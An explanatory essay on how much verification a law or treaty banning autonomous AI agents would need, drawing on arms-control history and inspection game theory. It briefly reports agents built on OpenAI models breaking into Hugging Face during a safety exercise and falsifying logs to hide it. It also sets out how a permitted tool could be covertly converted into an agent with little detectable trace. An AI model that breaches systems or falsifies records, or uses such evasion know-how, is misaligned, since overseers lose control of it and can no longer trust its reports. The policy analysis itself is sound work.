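# How much verification a tool-only AI rule needs to deter secret agent development

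## What a tool-only rule forbids and why violations may go unseen

A tool-only rule is a law or international agreement that lets developers build AI tools but forbids them to build autonomous general agents. A tool answers a question, makes a prediction or does one narrow job, and a person decides what to do with the result. An agent pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. The idea comes from researchers who fear that people could lose control of very capable AI systems. Most of the scenarios that worry them involve a system that acts by itself, and they think much of what the world wants from AI, such as faster medical research, doesn't require an agent.

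No tool-only regime exists. If one did, its inspectors would find violations hard to detect, because a developer can build an agent with much the same people, chips and code it would use to build a tool. Inspectors would miss some violations, and how many would depend a good deal on which kind of violation developers chose.

### Tools and agents

Suppose a chemist at a drug discovery company gives an AI system a list of 500 molecules and asks which are likely to bind to a certain protein. A tool returns a probability for each molecule and stops. Now suppose the chemist types "find a treatment for this disease" and goes home. An agent searches the literature, picks molecules, writes simulation code, orders samples from a supplier, reads the laboratory results, chooses the next batch and carries on for weeks. The same neural network (the trained mathematical structure at the core of a modern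 AI system) could be used in both.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) splits agency into three properties, each of which comes in degrees: affordances, the range of actions open to a system; goal-directedness, its preference for some outcomes over others; and intelligence. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A language model trained only to reproduce the patterns of human text has no goal in this sense, but developers usually give it one through later training. Even without that training, it can serve as an agent if the software around it puts a goal in its prompt. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would therefore deal with most of the risk of losing control.

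This is more encouraging for designers than for inspectors. Agency comes in degrees and can sit partly outside the model, so inspectors can't identify an agent by checking for any single component.

### What the main proposals would forbid

Bengio and colleagues propose a design they call Scientist AI. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine, which gives the probability that a proposed answer to a question is right. The system has no lasting goals. They would accept some narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, where the risk is small enough. They expect that others may build general agents anyway, and a Scientist AI could then screen those agents' proposed actions for harm. Their proposal is a research plan. They say that treaties and legislation have to accompany the technical work, but they don't draft any.

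The physicist Anthony Aguirre comes closer to a statute. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, locates the worst danger where high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence overlap. "Tool AI" is his name for controllable systems outside that overlap, and it includes competent agents if they are narrow. His rules tighten as a system becomes strong in more of the three properties:

| System | Before training | Before release |
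|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |
| Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

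A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Aguirre roughly equates 10^18 FLOP per second with a thousand H100s (Nvidia chips commonly used as a unit of AI computing power). His cap on use therefore corresponds to something like 100,000 H100s working on one system.

His only flat prohibition is on exceeding a cap on computing power. A general agent below the cap needs permission, and its maker faces strict liability, which means paying for harm without anyone having to prove fault. A tool-only rule would ban such agents regardless of how much computing power they used. Inspectors can check the cap by counting operations, at least in principle. The ban would be harder to verify because they would have to judge how autonomous a system is.

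Aguirre tries to write the judgement down by counting a system as strongly autonomous if it performs many-step tasks without much oversight or "can easily be made to perform" them. A developer who wants the lighter treatment for "passive" systems has to show that the system would stay passive even after modest modification. But he concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn autonomous. If he is right, the clause about modification forbids many of the best tools, but dropping it would mean that every strong tool could easily be made to violate the rule.

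### Three ways to break the rule

- Hidden training: a developer trains a new agent on chips that inspectors don't know about.
- Conversion: a developer takes a permitted tool, running on chips it has declared, and turns it into an agent.
- Retention: a developer keeps, or goes on running, an agent that existed before the rule did.

Of the possible violations, hidden training leaves the most physical evidence. Aguirre put the training of leading models, as of early 2025, at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. By his conversion, training at the upper figure would take ten thousand H100s about four months, and longer in practice because real clusters never run at full speed. Such a cluster needs a building, a large electricity supply, cooling and staff. It also needs chips from a very narrow supply chain, in which a single company, ASML, makes the machines that etch them. Concealment is still possible, and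 estimates of how many chips a state could hide vary.

Conversion and retention need little of that. Bengio and colleagues describe conversion as a misuse of their own design: a user asks the tool what an agent would do to reach some goal, outside software carries out the answer, the results go back in as the next question, and the loop repeats. This requires no new training run or building, and the electricity is used at a site that inspectors already expect to be busy. Only some code and the pattern of queries change, and companies guard these as trade secrets. Retention can be even harder to detect. A trained model is a file, and Aguirre points out that software costs almost nothing to copy and easily crosses borders. A stored copy draws no power until someone runs it. Aguirre estimates that running a model of GPT-4's generation at the speed of human reading and writing takes 10^15 to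 10^16 FLOP per second, or one to ten H100s. Models that reason at length before answering need hundreds or thousands of times more, so a serious covert agent might occupy a hundred to ten thousand chips. Better efficiency has probably lowered these figures since.

Much of this falls below the scale that verification researchers have studied. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), covers only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. It is concerned with limits on large-scale AI, not a tool-only rule. A single converted tool or a retained agent on a few dozen chips would fall below its threshold.

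Conversion can still be detected, because it happens on declared chips and a large operation with thousands of agents would exceed the RAND threshold. An agent that acts on the outside world may also be detected through its effects. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents also falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, which is a problem for verifying a rule by reading logs. But a covert agent that only does research inside its owner's laboratory need never touch anyone else's computers.

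### What inspectors would have to do

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party is doing, and verification means judging from that information whether the party is following the rule. For example, using a power meter to see that a data centre runs at full load all night is monitoring. Judging whether the load came from a forbidden agent or from a permitted tool with many customers is verification.

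Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to check that owners have declared the uses of their chips truthfully and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Hidden training is an undeclared use, while conversion mostly involves a false declaration. Catching conversion would require inspectors to examine the models, data and code on a working cluster without stealing them, and many of the technologies for this do not exist yet. Baker and colleagues also leave open whether a property that inspectors can test corresponds to what the rule is meant to control. This question is central to a tool-only rule, because someone would have to devise a test for "agent" before anyone could verify the absence of one.

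The detection probability is the chance that somebody notices a violation and recognises it as one. If sensors pick up 80% of conversions but analysts mistake half of those signals for ordinary business, the detection probability is 40%.

A false alarm is the opposite error, in which inspectors mistake honest activity for a violation. Conversion makes this error likely, because honest customers also send tools long chains of queries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 declared data centres secretly run agents, and that a test flags 80% of the violators and 5% of the honest sites. It would flag 8 violators and about 50 honest sites, so about six in seven accusations based on it would be wrong. Inspectors could demand stronger evidence before they accuse anyone, but they would then miss more real violations. Arms controllers faced the same trade-off and settled for adequate verification,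 which means catching significant violations in time to respond.

### Firms under a law, states under a treaty

The problem depends at least as much on who the violator is as on the method used. A government can demand a firm's records, license its data centres, question its employees and prosecute its executives. Aguirre would add personal liability for executives and board members in cases of gross negligence, with criminal penalties for the worst cases. A firm's employees can also quit and disclose what they know.

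A state answers to no higher authority. It can put a project on a military base, jail anyone who discusses it, and have its intelligence services attack the monitoring equipment. Verification tools that are good enough for companies may therefore fail against states. One example is confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that lets one party run agreed code on its private data and show another party only the result, with assurance that the agreed code produced it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a version in which each side keeps its own data private. He thinks such systems are probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not bet on them if the United States or China tried hard to break them, because their designers did not have great powers in mind.

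Aguirre's plan starts with companies, the easier party, which would be bound by American law. An agreement would follow between the United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips, with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The order makes sense, but it leaves a difficult case between the two, in which a government secretly shields a firm that breaks the rule. That government's inspectors would not want to look, and foreign inspectors would face a state's resources for concealment even though the violator is nominally a company.

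### Where things stand in late 2026

Agents are already on the market and widely used. Aguirre cited one commercial product, OpenAI's Operator, in March 2025, and AI companies now use agents for a growing share of their own research. A tool-only rule adopted today would therefore have to deal with the retention of many existing agents from the first day.

The nearest thing to a diplomatic venue is a dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' texts, in which they agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, talk again in November and set up a channel for reporting incidents. (The American text calls the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, while the Chinese text says "AI".) *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation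 and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, before a November summit in Shenzhen, that the dialogue should also cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command. Neither topic is a limit on what anyone may build.

Bessent said after the summit that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This sounds closer to a tool-only rule, but it concerns only one use of agents and leaves both countries free to build them. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

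It is hard to tell whether there is political support for going further. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but VOA also quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that same week. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be near the limit of what the two countries' relationship would allow.

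Most plans for verification research are still only proposals. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed that the government and industry form a consortium to prototype verification technology and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. It also called for research programmes at DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation. IFP is concerned with the automation of AI research rather than a ban on agents, though much of the equipment would presumably serve either purpose. It also recommends that Washington use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which were not among the topics Bessent listed before Shenzhen.

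## How arms control settled for less than certainty

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons by treaty while each assumed that the other might cheat. Neither could watch everything the other did, so American officials had to decide how much undetected cheating they could accept. They argued about this from the test-ban talks of the early 1960s until the end of the Cold War, and writers on AI treaties have since borrowed the resulting standard.

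### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article on verifying limits on AI, recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and the talks on a complete ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

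Both numbers, as Daley says, were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and inspections were also an opportunity to spy. No seismologist had worked out either number. Washington remained cautious about changing its number even after the treaty. An official history by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), the US body that handled such negotiations, records that the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted no public hint that the US might accept fewer inspections until officials had reviewed the matter.

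*The politics of verification*, a chapter of a 1985 book by the physicist Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that analysts can calculate the chance that a network of seismographs would detect a nuclear test of a given size. But they can't calculate whether deterring a violator takes a 90% chance of detection or only 30%.

According to Daley's summary, Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, concluded from disputes like this one that evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, because instruments have detection limits and evasion has drawbacks. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to take. For example, a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but estimates of how well it would work depended on guesses about geology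 and construction. Opponents of a ban could choose the guesses that most favoured a cheat and argue that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a treaty, while supporters could stress the difficulty of the technique and the consequences for a country that got caught.

### From adequate to effective

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s avoided the quarrel over inspectors by relying on satellites and other remote sensors. Richard Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the American delegation, and in 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law that governed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to Krass, the House had suggested "effective", but the Senate found "adequate" less ambiguous.

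Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, officials considered a treaty adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any militarily significant cheating in time for the United States to respond effectively. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, thought this put the Soviet Union in a "double bind", because cheating small enough to escape notice wouldn't be worth the political risk, and the United States would discover any cheating large enough to matter before it was too late to respond. This reasoning depended on both sides already having so many weapons that only a very large effort could change the balance.

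Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman estimated the chance of hiding a new weapons programme in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing. A new weapon has to go through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and they thought the United States could hope to detect every stage except research. If the chance of detection at each of the other four were only 50%, which they considered far too low, the chance of getting through all four unseen would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. A major programme also takes at least ten years, so there would probably be time to react. But they treated the chances of detection at the four stages as independent. A country that has found a way to hide its tests has probably thought about hiding its factories too, so its real chance of escape would be higher.

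The standard could tolerate a lot of cheating. Krass describes a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosive material, which treated verification as adequate if it would probably catch secret production of more than a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. This would let through 1% of the stockpile a year, which is a tonne of plutonium or 6.5 tonnes of enriched uranium. Krass estimated that this was enough for at least a thousand weapons, but he doubted that it would upset the strategic balance. Brown pointed out that a president who called such verification adequate would probably make the front page of the *New York Times*.

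At another hearing, a senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him and asked how Mrs Brown would feel about an adequately faithful husband, and Brown said he supposed it would depend on the alternative.

The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective" as the standard for verification. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) describes the new test as more stringent, with an emphasis on inspectors on the ground, and reports that the administration thought the SALT II treaty of 1979 had failed it. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first director of ACDA, said he would start with the strategically important limits and then work out how to verify them, even if satellites alone couldn't do it. He also wanted treaties that left less room for ambiguous situations. Krass thought the new word mainly served to mark a break with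 earlier presidents, since officials would still have to decide how much ambiguity to accept. Judging by what followed, he was right about the definition, which hardly changed, although the amount of inspection changed a great deal.

### Nitze's three tests

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. It let inspectors count the missiles, watch their destruction, return to the old bases at short notice and monitor the factory where the Soviets had assembled them. In the Senate hearings that followed, Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, defined effective verification. If the other side exceeded the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to be able to "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so "deny the other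 side the benefit of the violation". Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes this definition from a 1992 Senate report. Nitze had said much the same in a speech on 15 December 1987, which the State Department published. A copy is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988).

His definition contains three tests: the violation is significant, somebody detects it in time, and a response can deny the violator the benefit.

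Nitze defended the treaty mainly by arguing that the Soviets could not keep a militarily significant force secret. He admitted that they might hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of ruling that out, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in America. But the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without giving themselves away. *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports that Nitze told senators a secret force would be costly, risky and less reliable every year. William Colby, a former CIA director, told the same committee that the Soviets could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons" but not an effective military force (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

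Whether detection is timely depends on how long the violator needs to benefit from the violation and how long the response takes. Dewey reports that a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, went unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence didn't know to look for one. That delay may do little harm if the violator needs many years to benefit, but it is too long if the violator needs only one year.

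The response test is easy to forget because it has little to do with sensors. Dewey complained that the United States had caught the Soviets breaking agreements and had taken the cases to the joint commission that dealt with complaints, with minimal results. If so, verification had worked and the violator kept the benefit anyway. (What a response would have to include comes later.)

Secretary of State James Baker repeated the definition in 1992 for START, the treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) set out nearly the same standard for its successor, New START.

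### Why Krass thought no other standard would work

SIPRI's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of Krass's book, argues that a verification system can keep working only if its standard is the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond appropriately. Krass wrote this before Nitze's testimony, and he based his argument mostly on what happened when people asked for more than that.

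Some critics of SALT treated a treaty as a contract in which every breach mattered. Krass objected that inspectors would then have to look much harder at everything and would raise more false alarms, and that every alarm, true or false, would strain relations. Other critics wanted proof that there was no cheating at all. One of them, Amrom Katz, liked to say, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." This is true by definition, so no inspection could answer it. Although evidence can prove a violation, it can't prove complete compliance.

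Krass also claimed that arguments about verification very often stand in for arguments about military doctrine. People who thought nuclear weapons were useful only to deter other nuclear weapons didn't much mind if the Soviets hid a few, because America could still retaliate. People who thought even a small lead brought political power worried about a few hidden missiles and wanted stricter verification. Krass noted that three administrations had reported good Soviet compliance with SALT and that Reagan's had rejected the agreements on the same evidence.

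A dispute two years after his book fits the claim well. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the size of underground tests, and in 1987 American agencies had to judge whether the Soviets had exceeded the limit. The answer depended on a correction for the different geology of the two countries' test sites. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on the subject, recalls that the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA saw no probable violation, while ACDA, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defense secretary's office saw one. Reagan broke the tie by accusing the Soviets of a "likely" violation, and in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site, the first Bush administration withdrew the charge. Hafemeister believes the accusation served to relieve the pressure for a complete test ban. He was on one side of the dispute, so his account of the motive needs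 some caution, but the split between the agencies and the later reversal support the claim without it.

The people who raised doubts about verification may still have been right. Someone can oppose a treaty because of doctrine and also be correct that nobody can verify it.

### The case against tolerating small breaches

If a government knows that inspectors will overlook minor violations, it can commit many of them. A Heritage paper, *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), warned that verification had to guard against "incremental violations" that could eventually alter the military balance. Dewey added that uncertainties accumulate in the same way. In 1987 the United States did not know whether the heaviest Soviet missile carried ten warheads or fourteen, or how accurate another missile was, and the combination of several such uncertainties made any cheating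 more dangerous. A related objection is that a government that lets small breaches pass will find it harder to challenge large ones.

The two camps disagreed even about which breaches were small. Dewey listed the Krasnoyarsk radar among the most serious examples of militarily significant cheating. Hafemeister considered it a clear violation but not a militarily significant one, because it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

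The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, under the Republican Jesse Helms, took the strictest view of violations. Its report *START II Treaty* (1995), on a treaty to cut each side to 3,500 warheads, declares that "All violations, intentional or otherwise, are significant". It argues that every breach matters more when both sides have fewer weapons. William Perry, the defense secretary, had told the committee that a violation would have to add "many hundreds" of warheads to be militarily significant, but the committee wanted a lower threshold. Yet even this committee considered whether the United States could respond to a violation. It judged that the country could cope for the time being with a sudden Russian deployment of 2,500 extra warheads, because it could load more warheads onto its own submarine missiles and give bombers back their nuclear role.

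Hafemeister reviews the six violations of the INF Treaty that the US government listed in 1993. The Soviets had moved missiles on their launchers when the treaty prohibited it, left two missiles at a base past the removal deadline, and for ten days refused to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving a factory. He attributes most of this to sloppiness and procedural disagreements. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles.

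In a seventh, less reassuring case, the Soviets had transferred 72 SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect. The Americans found out only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was scrapping its share. The Soviets had declared and destroyed 239 missiles of this type, so the Americans had missed nearly a quarter of the total. Their negotiators had never asked about such transfers, partly because they didn't want to discuss similar missiles in West Germany. The treaty survived the discovery of these 72 short-range missiles. It collapsed in 2019 over one large dispute, about a new Russian cruise missile, rather than a build-up of minor ones.

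Hafemeister notes that Baker, repeating Nitze's definition in 1992, added that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations, even if they posed no immediate risk. This answers the objection well, because inspectors can record small breaches and look for a trend without treating each one as a crisis.

### The three tests for a tool-only rule

Nitze's tests concern missiles, but they carry over to secret agents without much rewording:

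| Test | INF Treaty | Tool-only rule |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | The hidden missiles would make a usable military force | The secret agent could shift the balance of power or create a serious risk that people lose control of it |
| Timely detection | The United States finds out before the force is ready | Somebody finds out before the agent has done the work its owner wants from it |
| Response | The United States can offset the force or have it dismantled | Others can shut the agent down or match it before its owner has gained an advantage they can't undo |

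Timely detection and an effective response may be very hard to achieve against software, but it's fairly clear what they mean. Inspectors can state a deadline for detection in days or months, as they already do for nuclear material, and governments can list the steps of a response and estimate how long each would take.

Significance is the hardest of the three to define, because there is no agreed measure of how capable an agent must be before it counts. Perry and the Senate committee disagreed about how many weapons would matter, but they could at least count warheads, missiles and bombers. Negotiators of a tool-only rule would first have to agree on what to count. They could use the computing power that went into an agent, the number of copies running, the length of the tasks it can finish alone, or its skill at some dangerous kind of work, but these measures can rank violations in opposite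 orders. One company might secretly run 5,000 agents that handle customer complaints, while another runs a single agent on 40 chips that designs better AI systems. The first company's violation is far larger by chips or copies, but the second's is probably the one that matters.

Two of the reasons for tolerating a few hidden missiles are also weaker for agents. A missile loses value if its owner can't test it or train a crew, but a company can test a secret agent inside its own data centre, and a stored copy doesn't decay. Brown's double bind relied on arsenals so large that a small addition made little difference, whereas a tool-only rule sets the permitted number of general agents at zero. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, had argued in 1961 that secret weapons matter more as legal arsenals shrink, so that ten hidden warheads are worth far more against an arsenal of 50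 than against one of 5,000. Krass replied that demands for verification had grown along with the arsenals, which is a good point about politics but doesn't refute Wiesner's arithmetic.

How much a secret agent is worth when nobody else has one depends on how much better it is than a permitted tool used by a skilled person. People disagree about this, much as they once disagreed about nuclear superiority. Those who think the first very capable agent would give its owner a lasting monopoly will call almost any undetected agent significant, while those who expect rivals to catch up within months can accept looser verification. Daley leaves both possibilities open, and notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity, which might have no equivalent in an AI race. If Krass was right about the Cold War, many arguments over whether a tool-only rule can be verified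 will really be about how powerful agents are.

Negotiators would probably end up counting a proxy for capability, as they did in the SALT treaties. According to Dewey, those treaties counted launchers because nobody could verify the number of warheads without inspections that Moscow refused. Computing power is the obvious proxy for AI, and Daley defends it as a near-term measure, though for an agreement on declaring large training runs, not for a tool-only rule. He doesn't expect it to last. Better algorithms can let a developer stay under the limit while building what it was meant to prevent, and a model can gain new abilities from extra computation in use, without a new training run. A high threshold set in chips would also exempt most converted tools, whatever they could do.

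## What chance of detection deters a violator

Simple algebra gives the chance of detection needed to deter a violator that weighs gains against losses, although Krass thought nobody could calculate whether it was 90% or only 30%. The calculation requires estimates of the gain and the loss, and most of the disagreement is about those estimates.

### The threshold

Suppose a company is thinking about secretly converting a permitted tool into an agent. Let G be what it gains if nobody detects the violation, and L what it loses if somebody does, with both measured against what it would have if it complied. Let p be the chance of detection. On average the violation earns the company

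(1 − p) × G − p × L

Complying earns zero on this scale. A company that cares only about the average outcome will therefore comply when the expression is negative, which happens when

p > G / (G + L)

If G equals L, the threshold is 50%. If the gain is twice the loss, it is 67%. The same formula also gives the loss that a violator must face at any given chance of detection:

| Chance of detection | Loss must exceed |
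|---|---|
| 10% | 9 times the gain |
| 30% | 2.3 times the gain |
| 50% | The gain |
| 67% | Half the gain |
| 90% | A ninth of the gain |

So either of Krass's numbers could be right, depending on the stakes. (A very large G pushes the threshold towards certainty, which a later section takes up.)

L depends on both the fine and how much the company keeps after it is caught. Suppose an undetected agent would be worth $100 million and the fine is $150 million. If the company keeps nothing, L is $150 million and the threshold is 40%. If inspectors arrive after the company has made $60 million that can't be recovered, L falls to $90 million and the threshold rises to 53%. If the company kept more than the fine, even certain detection wouldn't deter it. The fine is an example of deterrence by punishment, which discourages a violation by threatening a penalty afterwards. Catching the company before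 the agent has earned anything contributes to deterrence by denial, which discourages a violation by making it unlikely to succeed.

G depends partly on what the company thinks its rivals are doing. If it suspects that a competitor already runs secret agents, it will expect to fall behind by complying, and cheating will look better. A few suspected violations could therefore raise the threshold for everyone else.

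The chance of detection covers the whole violation, not a single visit. If inspectors have a 30% chance each month of noticing a hidden training run that lasts four months, their chance of noticing it at some point is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Like Milburn and Watman's estimate for weapons programmes, this calculation treats the chances as independent, which tends to overstate the chance of detection. Inspectors have far less opportunity to notice a tool that is converted into an agent and run for one weekend.

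Inspectors also have to recognise a violation when they see one. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, account for this by dividing G / (G + L) by the chance that an inspection catches a violation, which gives the minimum chance of inspection needed to deter cheating. If G equals L and inspections catch 80% of violations, inspectors must check 62.5% of the time. If inspections catch only 40%, the required rate is 125%, so the company would cheat even if inspectors checked every site.

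### When both sides can choose

Inspectors decide where and when to look, and a violator can take that into account. Game theorists study the problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces a party that would like to cheat if nobody were looking. Kolokoltsov and his co-authors start with a very small one. The first number in each cell is the developer's payoff and the second is the inspector's:

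| | Inspector looks | Inspector doesn't look |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Developer complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The developer complies if the inspector always looks, which makes looking a waste of money, but violates if the inspector never looks. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone, both sides act at random. The inspector looks two-thirds of the time, which is the threshold for a gain of 2 and a loss of 1. The developer violates a quarter of the time, because at that rate the inspector does equally well by looking or not looking.

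Oddly, a heavier penalty doesn't reduce violations in this game, a result Kolokoltsov and his co-authors credit to George Tsebelis. Suppose lawmakers double the penalty, so that a developer who gets caught loses 2 instead of 1. The inspector now needs to look only half the time. But the developer still violates a quarter of the time, because its rate of cheating depends on the inspector's costs, which haven't changed. This result depends on the inspector getting nothing from the penalty. In the general version of the game, the inspector collects the fine, so a higher fine reduces cheating somewhat.

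I don't expect any real inspectorate to follow the equilibrium exactly, but the mechanism is plausible, since a government that has just introduced harsh penalties may well think it needs fewer inspectors.

### Dresher's game

In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), the RAND mathematician Melvin Dresher extended the problem to inspections made over time. The inspector may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The violator can count the inspections and so knows how many remain.

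The smallest interesting case has two periods, one inspection and at most one violation. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the other side complies throughout, and the violator's score is the reverse. In the first period, four things can happen:

- The inspector looks and the violator violates. This is a catch, worth +1.
- The inspector looks and the violator waits. No inspections remain, so the violator safely cheats in the second period, worth −1.
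- The inspector holds back and the violator violates. This is a miss, worth −1.
- The inspector holds back and the violator waits. The inspector will certainly look in the second period, so the violator complies, worth 0.

Let x be the chance that the inspector looks first. Against a violator who cheats at once, the inspector averages x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1. Against one who waits, the average is −x. A violator will pick whichever is worse for the inspector, so the inspector does best by making the two averages equal. Setting 2x − 1 = −x gives x = 1/3. The value of the game, meaning the average score when both play well, is −1/3. The same calculation for the violator gives a 1/3 probability of cheating at once.

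The inspector usually saves the visit, because using it in the first period leaves the second unprotected. But the inspector still loses on average. Played this way, the game ends in a catch one time in nine, an undetected violation four times in nine and full compliance four times in nine.

In the general case, as set out by von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, n periods and m inspections give the violator an average gain of

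C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This makes it possible to put the 1963 quarrel over three inspections or seven into numbers. Suppose a country could disguise one secret test as any of 20 suspicious tremors a year (an invented figure), and that an inspection would always expose it. With three inspections, the country's average gain is 0.72 of what an undetected test is worth. With seven it is 0.37, and with ten it is 0.15.

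Ten inspections for 20 tremors are too few to deter a violator when gain and loss are equal, even though the average rate of 50% should be just enough, because the violator can wait to see whether the inspector runs out of visits. Von Stengel mentions a possible extension of the model in which a treaty sets an overall frequency of inspection, with a public random draw, instead of a fixed number. If every tremor had a slightly better than even chance of a visit, regardless of how many visits came before, the violator would gain nothing by waiting. But in some years the inspectors would need more than ten visits, and the inspected country would have to agree to that in advance.

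A tool-only rule would have to handle repeated violations, since a company could convert a tool into an agent many times. In von Stengel's version, the violator may cheat more than once and the rewards may differ, as when a thief steals nuclear material in batches and the last batch completes a bomb. The inspector's best schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, so inspectors don't need to know what they have missed. This result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to what it would have earned and if inspections never fail. The second condition is unrealistic for inspectors looking for agents in a busy data centre.

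### Why inspectors should announce the odds

Dresher scored a catch as a victory for the inspector. The mathematician Michael Maschler pointed out in 1966 that it is a kind of defeat, because the inspections failed to prevent a violation. A catch is still better than a miss, so it can be scored as −1/2 for the inspector, with the violator's scores unchanged.

The inspector still looks first with probability 1/3, but the violator now cheats at once with probability 2/3, and the inspector's average falls to −2/3. Now suppose the inspector announces the one-in-three chance beforehand and lets a roulette wheel decide, so that the violator can check the odds and the inspector can't change them. At those odds the violator gains equally from cheating at once and from waiting, so if the inspector raises them slightly, the violator complies in the first period. Two times in three the inspector still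 has its visit left, and the violator complies in the second period too. One time in three the inspector has used its visit, and the violator cheats. The inspector never catches anybody, but its average is −1/3, half the loss it suffers without the announcement.

The announcement works because it stops the inspector from saving the visit for the second period when they expect compliance in the first. The violator knows the inspector would prefer to wait, so a promise to inspect that the inspector can quietly break does not deter. A binding schedule makes the inspector look even when everybody is complying, rather than only when the violator cheats fairly often.

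Ferguson and Melolidakis note in *On the Inspection Game* that in arms control an inspector may reasonably announce a random strategy, but the other party may not. A government that has signed a treaty can hardly announce that it will violate it at random.

For a tool-only rule, commitment would probably mean a public lottery that picks data centres for inspection, with a budget that politicians can't easily cut. After five years without a violation, a legislature will be tempted to pay for fewer inspectors. This is the temptation in Maschler's game, and giving in to it would bring the violations back. Under Dresher's original scoring, where a catch counts as a win, the inspector gains nothing from commitment. An agency that judges itself by how many violators it catches may therefore see no reason to commit.

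### Certainty and severity

The threshold formula suggests that governments could make up for poor detection with enormous penalties, but that improving detection is more efficient. When the gain G equals the loss L, raising the chance of detection by a tenth discourages a violator twice as much as raising the loss by a tenth, because detection takes away the gain as well as imposing the loss.

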